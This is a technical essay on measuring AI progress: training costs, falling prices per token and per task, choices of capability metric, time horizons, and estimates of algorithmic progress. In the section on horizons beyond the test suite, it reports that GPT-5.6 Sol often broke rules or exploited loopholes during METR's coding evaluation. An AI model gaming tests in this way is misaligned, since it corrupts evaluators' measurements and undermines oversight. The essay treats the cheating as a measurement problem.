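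Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites a later, higher estimate by Epoch AI, that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. This figure covers only frontier language models, while Cottier and colleagues included other kinds of model and went back to 2015, so the two rates don't show that growth has accelerated. If costs grew from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, a training run at the start of 2027 would cost about $1 billion at 2.4-fold growth a year and nearly $5 billion at 3.5-fold.

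### What happens when spending replaces compute

Training compute C is spending S multiplied by the operations that a dollar buys, H. In logarithms,

$$\log C = \log S + \log H$$

Suppose that capability is y = α + β log C, and that log S grows by G_S a year and log H by G_H. Whenever log S rises by 1, log H has risen by G_H/G_S. A regression over time that leaves H out attributes the effect of both to spending:

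$$y = \alpha' + \beta\left(1 + \frac{G_H}{G_S}\right)\log S$$

If, for example, spending grows 2.5-fold a year and operations per dollar grow 1.4-fold, then G_H/G_S is ln 1.4 / ln 2.5, or 0.37, and the slope on spending is about 1.37 times the slope on compute. The 0.79 log-odds that Mertens and colleagues found for ten times the compute would become 1.08 for ten times the spending.

The larger slope correctly describes a period in which budgets grew tenfold over two and a half years while chips improved. It would overstate the gain for a developer who raises their budget tenfold this year. That developer has to buy all their compute at this year's prices, so they should expect a gain of 0.79.

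The rates of 2.5 and 1.4 roughly match Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth. Multiplying its growth in the number of chips by its growth in training time gives 2.6-fold a year for chip-hours, while chip speed grew 1.41-fold. But the multiplier is sensitive to the rates, because it equals the logarithmic growth of compute divided by that of spending. With Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2-fold growth in compute, the multiplier is 1.64 if spending grew 2.4-fold and 1.15 if it grew 3.5-fold. These estimates come from different sets of models. The 1.4-fold figure also measures chips at 32-bit precision, which leaves out the one-time gains from switching to shorter number formats. A researcher converting a slope should therefore measure both growth rates on the models in the regression.

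The multiplier is smaller when developers in the sample also differ in spending at any given date. In general it is 1 + δ, where δ is the slope from regressing log H on log S. Suppose the growth rates are as before, the models are spread evenly over six years, and developers' log spending has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude at each date. If everyone pays the same price for compute at a given time, the multiplier is 1.18. Fixed effects for each period reduce it to 1 because the intercepts absorb the shared price, though not discounts that only the largest buyers get.

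If a regression measures inputs in dollars and includes a linear control for release date, the date coefficient captures gains in hardware price-performance. The estimated yearly fall in the dollar cost of reaching a fixed capability then reflects both cheaper operations and algorithmic progress. Researchers also can't use spending to check compute if both estimates come from the same chip-hours, because an error in the hours shifts both in the same direction.

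### Prices per token, per run and per task

One can also measure the price of using a model of a given capability, and how fast that price falls, instead of using dollars as the input. The result depends on whether the price is per token, per task or per correct answer. Providers charge per token, with separate rates for input and output, so the price of a benchmark run is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by its rate, added together. Dividing this by the number of tasks gives a price per task, but that includes the tasks the model fails. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) instead proposes the expected cost of one correct answer. If an attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs $0.20 on average, provided that someone can tell which answers are correct.

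Price per token and price per task can move in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, so the price per output token must have risen nearly threefold.

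The average price of a token also depends on the mix of tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports coding agents' token use and its cost at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At the lowest reasoning setting, 90 per cent of the tokens were cached input, which the provider has already processed and charges little for. Cached input made up 27 per cent of the bill, and output made up 54 per cent despite being under 4 per cent of the tokens. Many price studies assume three input tokens for every output token and ignore caching. For these agents, that formula would overstate the average price of a token about sixfold.

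### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that matched a given score on one of six benchmarks, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of its price per token. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest rates come from short series. On GPQA Diamond, the lowest price for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from $6.00 to $0.18 per million tokens in under eight months, and the regression through four models gave a rate of 400-fold a year. In Epoch AI's longest series, the price of matching GPT-3 on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from $60 to $0.07 per million tokens in almost three years, or roughly tenfold a year.

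Epoch AI excluded reasoning models from this study because they use many more tokens per answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included them by pricing whole benchmark runs between April 2024 and November 2025. They regressed the logarithm of the price on the log-odds of the score and the date:

$$\log(\text{price}_{it}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}_i) + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

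The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. In that sample, the price of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, the estimate of 4.7-fold is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

The result also depends on which variable is the outcome. Gundlach and colleagues ran a second regression on the same GPQA models, with score as the outcome and price and date as inputs. Dividing its date coefficient (0.68) by its price coefficient (0.57) gives another estimate of the yearly fall in price at a fixed score. If price is in base-10 logarithms, as the two sets of results together imply, this fall is about 16-fold. Noise in the scores makes the first regression understate the fall, and noise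 in the prices makes the second overstate it, so the true rate may lie in between.

That second regression also shows how much of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending on each answer. Without the control for price, GPQA scores rose by 1.30 log-odds a year, about twice as fast as with it. The price of running the record-holding model on the three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The total price can rise even as each operation gets cheaper, because a new record can require many more operations.

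*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds much slower declines using two kinds of price index. A *matched-model* index follows the price of each model after its release. A *hedonic* index regresses the logarithm of price on capability and a separate effect for each month, and the month effects show how price changes at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index of token prices fell 7 per cent a year, and the hedonic index fell about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The matched-model index fell less because companies mostly left the prices of existing models alone and released better ones at similar prices.

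Zhu's hedonic rate also depends on the months in the sample. Two months account for half the fall in the index, which did not fall from January to July 2026. An earlier version of the paper included August 2026 and reported a much faster decline. Zhu then found that the August drop came from a change of data source, since the median price of the models observed in both July and August had not changed.

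The trend in the price per completed task depends on how many months each regression covers. With 7 months, the series starts in September 2025, and the hedonic index rises by 0.79 a year in logarithms while the matched-model index rises by 0.08. With 13 months, the series starts in March 2026, and the hedonic index falls faster than the matched-model index, by 0.48 a year compared with 0.23. The intervals for all the hedonic rates, and for all the gaps between the two indices, include zero. Zhu withdrew the earlier version's per-task result and now concludes that the data do not establish a decline. Zhu had only one measurement of the tokens each model uses per task, taken in July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months.

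Another Epoch AI report, *The Plunging Price of Thought* by Emberson and Roodman (2026), has better coverage of the cheapest ways to complete a task. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes its results. Since 2023, the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could reach a certain score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

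*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks prices within market segments instead of at a fixed capability. It finds that prices halve every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-range ones.

| Study | What it prices | What it holds fixed | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model | Benchmark score | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman, via Pplware | Questions, answered the cheapest way | Benchmark score | 13-fold |
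| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs on the best-value models | Benchmark score | 5- to 12-fold |
| Du | Tokens | Market tier | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | Tokens across the market | Estimated capability | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, matched-model | Tokens from continuing models | The model itself | 1.07-fold |

Part of the gap comes from when each study starts measuring. Emberson and Roodman find that the price of achieving a given score falls 66 per cent a quarter just after a model first reaches it, and 32 per cent a quarter two years later. These rates are equivalent to 75-fold and about 5-fold declines a year. So a study that starts each series with the first model to reach a score, as Epoch AI's token study does, will find faster declines than one that covers the whole market.

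The difference between Zhu's and Epoch AI's results probably comes more from the periods they cover than from looking only at the cheapest models. In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the threshold. Epoch AI dates its token-price results to between April 2023 and March 2025, and most of that period precedes Zhu's first month of data.

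### Price is not cost

All these studies use what providers charge, which is the cost of running the model plus a margin. The margin can be negative if a company sells below cost to attract customers. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. This would explain why prices fall fastest at the start, but they did not test it. List prices also leave out discounts to large customers. If these discounts have grown, actual prices have fallen faster than the studies report.

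Gundlach and colleagues try to remove profit margins by looking at open models, which anyone can download and run. Competition among hosts should keep the price of these models close to the cost of the hardware. In the best-value sample, the price fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics. Dividing by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves a factor of about 3, which they attribute to better algorithms. This result depends on restricting the sample to best-value models. Across all the open models tested on GPQA Diamond, the same calculation gives 0.85, which would mean algorithms got slightly worse, although the interval runs from 0.43 to 1.70.

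Although a buyer deciding whether to use a model needs to know its price, cost is the better measure for a regression meant to explain technical progress. Price is a proxy for cost, and its error changes with competition.

### Ratios that contain the input

"Capability per dollar" is also a tempting variable for comparing training runs. Regressing it on spending creates a correlation even when capability and spending are unrelated, because spending is on both sides of the equation. Take four invented models:

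| Spending ($ million) | Tasks solved | Tasks solved per $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 60 | 15 |
| 8 | 40 | 5 |

The correlation between tasks solved and log spending is exactly zero. The correlation between log tasks per dollar and log spending is −0.97, with a slope of −1. An analyst who saw only the last column might conclude that large budgets make developers wasteful.

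The reason is that log(Y/S) = log Y − log S. If the slope of log Y on log S is b, the slope of the ratio is b − 1, which is negative whenever output grows less than in proportion to spending, as it usually does in scaling laws. Measurement error in spending makes the slope more negative. Suppose output is proportional to spending, so b is 1 and the ratio should be flat. If error in the spending figures reduces the estimated b to 0.8, the ratio appears to fall with a slope of −0.2.

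Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of AI agents with the cost of paying people to do the same tasks. Among tasks the agents completed, the ratio of agent cost to human cost was no higher for long tasks than for short ones. Task length is the time a person takes, so it also enters the human cost in the denominator. If the agents cost the same whatever the length, the ratio would fall with a slope of −1. A flat ratio therefore means their cost rose about in proportion to the time a person would need. Errors in the human times would push the slope down, so the true ratio may rise with length, which would make long tasks less affordable than they look.

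The remedy is to regress log Y on log S and compare the slope with 1. This does not remove the measurement error, but the researcher can then correct the slope for attenuation in the usual way.

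## Choosing a measure of capability

Even with perfectly measured inputs, the slope of a regression depends on the researcher's choice of outcome. Loss, accuracy, log-odds and time horizon can all describe the same models, but each follows a different curve as compute grows.

### One compute series in four units

Fogelson and colleagues, building on work by Schaeffer and colleagues, link these measures with a simple account of how a language model answers a question. Let ℓ be the loss above the irreducible floor E. Setting aside what no model could predict, the model produces the right token with a probability of about e^(−ℓ). If an answer takes T tokens, every token has to be right, and mistakes are independent of one another, then

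$$\text{accuracy} = (e^{-\ell})^T = e^{-\ell T}, \qquad \ell = A\,C^{-\gamma}$$

The same account gives a *time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If length is measured in tokens, the horizon is ln 2/ℓ.

The table applies this to answers of 10 tokens. The losses come from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, and assume the best split between parameters and data. The last two rows describe training runs far larger than any known.

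| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Accuracy | Log-odds | Horizon (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.14 | 4% | −3.18 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 24% | −1.14 | 4.9 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 54% | 0.14 | 11 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.85 | 76% | 1.15 | 25 |
| 10³⁰ | 1.83 | 89% | 2.05 | 57 |

Each row has 100 times the compute of the row above. The improvement in loss shrinks from 0.18 to 0.02, so by that measure compute has almost stopped helping by the last row. Accuracy gains 20 points, then 29, 22 and 13, so progress seems to speed up and then slow down. The horizon grows 2.3-fold with each row.

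Log-odds only partly straighten the accuracy curve. They would make it a straight line if accuracy followed a symmetric S-shaped curve in log compute, but this curve is lopsided. The slope per tenfold increase in compute falls from 1.02 between the first two rows to 0.45 between the last two. The choice of units could therefore explain some of the drop from 1.10 to 0.47 that Mertens and colleagues found between smaller and larger models, although their models also differed in many other ways.

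When accuracy is high, the error rate is roughly ℓT, so it falls as a power of compute. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected exponents give about 49 times.

These figures illustrate shapes and do not predict the scores of real models. Models can correct their own mistakes, and many questions can be answered in more than one acceptable wording.

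### Guessing, floors and ceilings

On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25 per cent. Ordinary log-odds treat that score as a sign of some ability. To correct for guessing, one measures the score s from the guessing rate c instead of from zero:

$$\ln\frac{s-c}{1-s}$$

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis, derives this correction for guessing from item response theory, a statistical framework for exams that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. If a model's score on a four-option test rises from 30 to 40 per cent, its ordinary log-odds rise by 0.44 and its corrected log-odds by 1.25. If the score rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the increases are 0.81 and 0.86 respectively. Without the correction, compute therefore appears to help weak models less than it does.

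The correction also magnifies noise near the guessing rate. On a 200-question test, a score of 30 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points. Within one standard error either way, the corrected log-odds range from −3.7 to −2.1, more than four times as wide a range as at a score of 60 per cent. A model that scores 24 per cent through bad luck has no corrected log-odds. Dropping such models while keeping weak models that were lucky makes the weakest group look better and flattens the slope. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the raw scores avoids the need to drop models, because the curve can pass above a point below the guessing rate.

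Ceilings cause the opposite problem. If 5 per cent of the questions have wrong answers in the key, a perfect model scores 95 per cent. When a model's score rises from 90 to 94 per cent, its ordinary log-odds rise by 0.55, but log-odds calculated using the true ceiling of 95 per cent rise by 1.65. Researchers rarely know the exact ceiling, so scores near the top of an old benchmark are a poor basis for estimating a slope.

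### Combining benchmarks

A single benchmark separates models only over a limited range of capability, so a series long enough for a regression usually has to combine several benchmarks. There are two main ways to do this.

Ruan and colleagues extract their combinations of scores by *principal component analysis*. This finds the weighted sum that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures most of what remains, and so on. Three components account for about 97 per cent of the variation. The first, which resembles an average of all the scores, serves as a measure of general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third emphasises programming. For a model m in family f, they write

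$$S_m = \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

where S is the set of component scores. The slope θ and the intercept ν belong to the family, so families can differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

Ruan and colleagues extract the components without using compute data. They then assume that the components rise linearly with log compute within a family, and their conversion to Llama-2-equivalent FLOP depends on this assumption. It held well for the first component in the families they checked, with an R² of at least 0.94. It cannot hold indefinitely, because the components are weighted sums of raw scores and no score can exceed 100 per cent. The method also requires scores for nearly every model on nearly every test.

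*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds back into a score. C stands for capability instead of compute. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard.

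The data are 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover just under a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. This is enough to compare even models that have no benchmark in common, because some models were scored on several benchmarks, and their scores show how much harder one benchmark is than another.

This method, unlike Ruan and colleagues', assumes nothing about compute or release dates, so a researcher can regress the resulting capabilities on log compute to see how close to linear the relationship is.

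The method assumes one number can describe a model. In the Rosetta Stone data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The mix of tests therefore affects which developer looks more efficient. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions and answers would be the same. The overall trend is less sensitive to the mix of tests. When the team repeatedly dropped a random selection of benchmarks, the estimated growth of frontier capability mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis.

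Difficulty estimates are least reliable for new benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them. The curve is nearly flat there, so a large change in difficulty hardly changes the predicted score. The Rosetta Stone team thinks its estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high.

### An arbitrary zero and unit

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference between the two enters the formula. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine where the scale starts or how large its unit is. The Rosetta Stone paper sets both by convention, giving WinoGrande, an easy language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

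On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Percentage comparisons of these scores depend on where the zero is set. GPT-5's score is 66 per cent higher than GPT-4's, but moving the zero down by 1 would change the figure to 40 per cent, so neither figure shows how much more capable GPT-5 is. Differences between scores can be compared with each other. The model o1-mini is 0.56 above GPT-4, about half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and that proportion would be the same with any zero and unit.

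In a regression, these conventions affect the intercept and the size of the slope, but not the slope's sign, its statistical significance or the R². They also do not affect the ratio of two slopes from the same regression, which is why the Rosetta Stone estimate of algorithmic progress does not depend on the unit. But researchers should not take the logarithm of such a score and report the slope as an exponent, because a percentage change in capability is meaningless without a true zero.

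Even the differences between models' capability scores depend on the choice of curve. The Rosetta Stone paper also tried a *clipped linear* function, in which the benchmark score rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 per cent and is flat outside that range. It fitted about as well as the logistic, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864. The two curves space models differently when benchmark scores are near 0 or 100 per cent, so capability that rises linearly with log compute under one curve may bend under the other. The fits are so similar that they give little reason to prefer either curve.

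### Capability scores as proxies for size

Size affects performance on most benchmarks, so a method that looks for what benchmark scores have in common might mostly recover size. The construct-validity thesis investigated this with 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems. It used factor analysis, which, unlike principal component analysis, allows each subtask to have its own error. One factor explained 72 per cent of the subtasks' shared variance. The analysis did not use model size, yet the factor correlated with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.474). The thesis concludes that the factor is a proxy for size, and criticises Ruan and colleagues' first component on the same grounds.

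Regressing a proxy for size on size would be circular. In the extreme case, where a "capability" score is just log N plus random noise, its slope on log N is 1, whatever the models can do. Its slope on log compute reflects only how developers divide compute between parameters and data. If they all used the best split, this slope would be about 0.5, the exponent a that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated.

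The thesis does not show that real scores come close to this extreme. If larger models are more capable, a valid score will also correlate with size. Size explains less than half of the factor's variation (R² = 0.474). When the thesis removed the estimated effect of size from each subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of similar size, those that do well on one subtask still tend to do well on others, so the scores share something besides size.

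As a remedy, the thesis proposes a *structured capabilities model*, in which the logarithm of the parameter count helps to determine the capability factors. Two large factors then replace the dominant one, explaining 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But nearly the same pair, at 41 and 37 per cent, appears when the thesis converts the scores to guessing-corrected log-odds and leaves size out. The conversion to log-odds seems to have removed the dominant factor, which weakens the case that this factor really reflected model size.

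The new model predicted results on held-out subtasks with an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Its capability scores are unsuitable as the outcome in a regression on model size, because they were calculated partly from size. It is safer to build the score from test results alone, then check that it predicts performance on other tests among AI models of similar size.

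### Bounded and unbounded measures

Researchers usually measure time horizons for real models by how long tasks take people, not by tokens. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, publishes estimates of the 50 per cent horizon. Researchers estimate this horizon by fitting a logistic curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

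The Rosetta Stone paper found that its capability scores predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Each additional unit of capability corresponds to a horizon roughly 40 times longer.

In the data that Fogelson and colleagues use, the horizon at 50 per cent success is five times the horizon at 80 per cent. Doubling the length of a task therefore lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.60. If every task were a chain of equally hard, independent steps, the ratio would be 3.1. The observed success rates fall more gradually with length, perhaps because tasks of the same length vary considerably in difficulty.

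If the curve keeps its shape as models improve, doubling the horizon adds 0.60 to the log-odds of success at every task length. The effect on raw success rates varies with task length. When the horizon rises from one hour to two, success on four-hour tasks rises from 23 to 36 per cent, but success on four-minute tasks rises only from 91 to 95 per cent.

Fogelson and colleagues apply this relation to their two developers, one with a growing budget and one with a fixed one. Both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023. For both, hardware improves 1.36-fold a year, and algorithms and data together improve 2.8-fold. The growing budget increases threefold a year. The developer with the growing budget doubles its horizon every seven months, and the other follows the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. The table gives the results of their formulas.

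| Years after GPT-4 | Horizon, growing budget | Horizon, fixed budget | Success on 4-hour tasks, growing budget | Success on 4-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

The gap in success rates widens from 13 points to 47 and then narrows to 8, while the ratio of the horizons grows from 3 to more than 200. The compute is the same in both comparisons, so an analyst could cite success rates to argue that small developers catch up, or horizons to argue that they fall far behind.

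Fogelson and colleagues prove that this happens in general. On any measure with an upper limit, the gap eventually disappears because both developers approach the same limit. On an unbounded measure that grows smoothly enough, it disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C. The threshold is log log C because taking one logarithm turns exponential growth into two straight lines whose ratio settles to a constant, and taking a second turns that constant ratio into a constant gap.

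The gap between the two developers' success rates on four-hour tasks narrows over time, but the gap in log-odds, which have no upper limit, widens by about 0.46 a year. The more useful measure depends on what people want from the model. After ten years, someone who only needs four-hour tasks done would see little difference between the developers, whereas someone who wants to delegate ever longer projects would see an enormous one. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat any human champion, so a higher win rate against people is no longer worth paying for, although stronger engines still beat weaker ones.

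The figures in the table are stylised and not forecasts. The seven-month doubling time comes from a long-run trend, and the Rosetta Stone paper cites evidence that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

### Horizons beyond the test suite

A time horizon has no upper limit in theory, but researchers have to estimate it from a finite set of tasks. The error can be large, as METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

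The model often broke the rules or exploited loopholes. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimated horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range is less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top is eight times the bottom under the usual rule and almost 900 times when the cheating attempts are left out. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the suite has no tasks hard enough to show where its success rate falls to 50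 per cent, so the horizon depends on extending the fitted curve past the data.

An error like this can greatly change a regression's slope, because the newest models often have the most compute and the least certain horizons. In a regression on five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, changing the last model's horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours multiplies the estimated growth in horizon per tenfold increase in compute by 1.9. A threefold gain would become a 5.7-fold one.

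Excluding models that exceed the suite's range would bias the slope downwards, because it removes models for being capable. With a regression for *censored* data, the researcher can instead record only that a horizon is above some limit. This would help if the cheating attempts counted as successes, but under METR's usual rule the estimate is 11.3 hours, which is within the range of the tasks. The researcher has to decide whether exploiting a loophole is part of the capability under study, and should report the slope under each scoring rule if the choice of rule changes it much.

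## Separating the effect of compute from the passage of time

The models with the most training compute are mostly recent, and recent models also benefit from better architectures, data and training methods. If a researcher regresses capability on compute across models from several years, the slope includes some of the gain from those better methods. Suppose that capability is

$$y = k \ln C + m t + \varepsilon$$

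where C is training compute, t is the release date in years and m is what a year of better methods adds at fixed compute. In a large sample, a regression of y on ln C alone gives a slope of

$$k + m\delta$$

where δ is the slope from regressing t on ln C, or how much later the models with more compute tend to come out. The extra term, mδ, is *omitted-variable bias*. It disappears only if methods stand still or if compute is unrelated to date.

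In this made-up sample, ten times the compute adds 0.4 to capability and a year of better methods adds 0.3:

| Release | Compute (FLOP) | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁴ | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 10²⁵ | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 10²⁵ | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 10²⁶ | 2.4 |

A line through all four models rises by 0.7 for every tenfold increase in compute. That is 0.3 more than the effect of compute alone, as the formula predicts, because models with ten times the compute came out one year later on average.

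A slope that is too steep makes algorithmic progress look too slow. With the correct slope of 0.4 per tenfold increase in compute, better methods add 0.3 a year. That is equivalent to 0.3/0.4 of a tenfold increase, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 10^0.75, or 5.6, each year. A slope of 0.7 attributes more of the improvement between 2023 and 2025 to compute, leaving only 0.15 a year for methods. It also makes each unit of that remainder equivalent to less compute, so the estimated yearly reduction falls to a factor of 10^(0.15/0.7), or 1.6.

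One remedy is to add the release date to the regression, so that the compute slope comes from comparing models released at about the same time. This works perfectly in the example, where each year has a small and a large model. In real samples, however, date and compute rise together, which increases the standard errors of both coefficients. If the correlation between log compute and date is r, the standard errors are multiplied by 1/√(1 − r²), or about 2.3 when r is 0.9. Controlling for date also makes errors in the compute estimates flatten the compute slope more.

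### Slopes from models that share a recipe

The other remedy is to estimate k from models that differ in scale but not in methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with the capability scores it extracts from many benchmarks. For each model m,

$$\text{capability}_m = k \ln C_m + b_m$$

where b represents the quality of the training recipe. Every model in a family has the same b, so a line through the family's scores gives k. With k known, subtracting k ln C from any other model's capability gives that model's b. The team then fits a line to b against release date for models that were at the frontier when they came out. The slope of that line is Δb, the yearly improvement in recipes. A developer with a recipe that is better by Δb can reach the same capability with k ln C lower by Δb, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

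The team had enough data for three families, all Meta's, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. Among frontier models that were not distilled, Δb was 0.297. The central estimate is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

The table shows how the estimate changes with the source of k. Its last column covers a different set of models, those that set a new high for b, whether or not they were the most capable.

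| Source of k | k | Δb per year, capability frontier | Yearly gain, capability frontier | Yearly gain, recipe-quality frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 30-fold |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6-fold | 9-fold |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 8-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold | 3.5-fold |

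(The rounded values for LLaMA 3.1 would give 28-fold. The published 20 presumably comes from unrounded ones.)

The estimates vary so much because k affects Δb as well as dividing it. If frontier capability rises by ΔS a year while compute grows by a factor of G, then Δb is ΔS − k ln G, and

$$\text{yearly gain} = \frac{e^{\Delta S / k}}{G}$$

Setting ΔS to 0.6 and G to 5.6 nearly reproduces every capability-frontier figure in the table except LLaMA 3.1's, for which it gives 26. Near the central estimate, lowering k by 10 per cent raises the yearly gain by about half. The three families' slopes have a standard error of about 0.024 around their average. Raising k by that much reduces the gain from 6-fold to about 4-fold, while lowering it by the same amount increases the gain to about 12-fold. The Rosetta Stone paper gives a full range of 1-fold to 50-fold.

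LLaMA 3.1 accounts for the high estimates. Its low slope means that extra compute helped less within that family, so more of the industry's progress must be attributed to better recipes. The team cannot explain the low slope and trusts this estimate less than the others, but found no strong reason to exclude it. Even without LLaMA 3.1, the evidence for k would be eight models from one company.

Pooling all models with a compute estimate gives many more observations and a narrow 95 per cent interval for k, from 0.19 to 0.24. The team thinks this slope is too high, for the reason shown in the four-model example. The interval reflects only sampling error, not this bias, so its narrowness is a poor reason to prefer the pooled estimate.

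The team also regressed on compute and release date together, which gave a yearly gain of about 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 40. Combined with the date coefficient of 0.37, that gain implies a k of about 0.12. Omitted-variable bias would explain the difference between this k and the pooled 0.22 if models with ten times the compute were released about 0.6 years later on average. But errors in the compute figures may have made this k too low. The family average lies between the two, so it is the most believable of the three, although it is based on only 12 models.

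The main analysis leaves out distilled models because their recorded compute excludes the compute used for the teacher model. Including them adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a k of 0.15. The average k falls slightly to 0.1625 and the yearly gain is about 5-fold, so including them matters much less than the choice between families and pooling. Outsiders often cannot tell which models are distilled. The team thinks OpenAI's o3, a frontier model, might be partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

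### Three-fold, six-fold and sixty-fold

A much-cited figure for algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), who collected the losses of about 230 language models on three standard texts, published between 2012 and 2023. They added time to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues by assuming that each year of better methods multiplies a model's parameters and data by constant factors. In most versions they left out the irreducible loss, which their data could not pin down:

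$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\, e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}} t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\, e^{-\beta_{\text{year}} t}$$

The data needed for a given loss then halves every (β/β_year) ln 2 years, and the parameters needed halve every (α/α_year) ln 2 years. Since compute is 6ND, the yearly rates at which the data and parameters needed fall add up to the rate for compute. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed halves about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their 90 per cent interval of about 2 to 22 months corresponds to yearly reductions of 64-fold to 1.5-fold.

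Like the calculation from capability scores, this one divides a time coefficient by a resource coefficient, and it is just as sensitive to the resource coefficient. If Whitfill is right that this regression underestimates the exponent on data, the error directly affects the 3-fold figure.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds much higher rates. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The post combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each of several capability levels, it takes the first model to reach the level and each later model that did so with less compute than any before. A line fitted to the logarithm of these models' compute over time gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.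 The median rate across levels is 16-fold per year, and an average with subjective weights is 1.76 orders of magnitude, or about 60-fold, per year.

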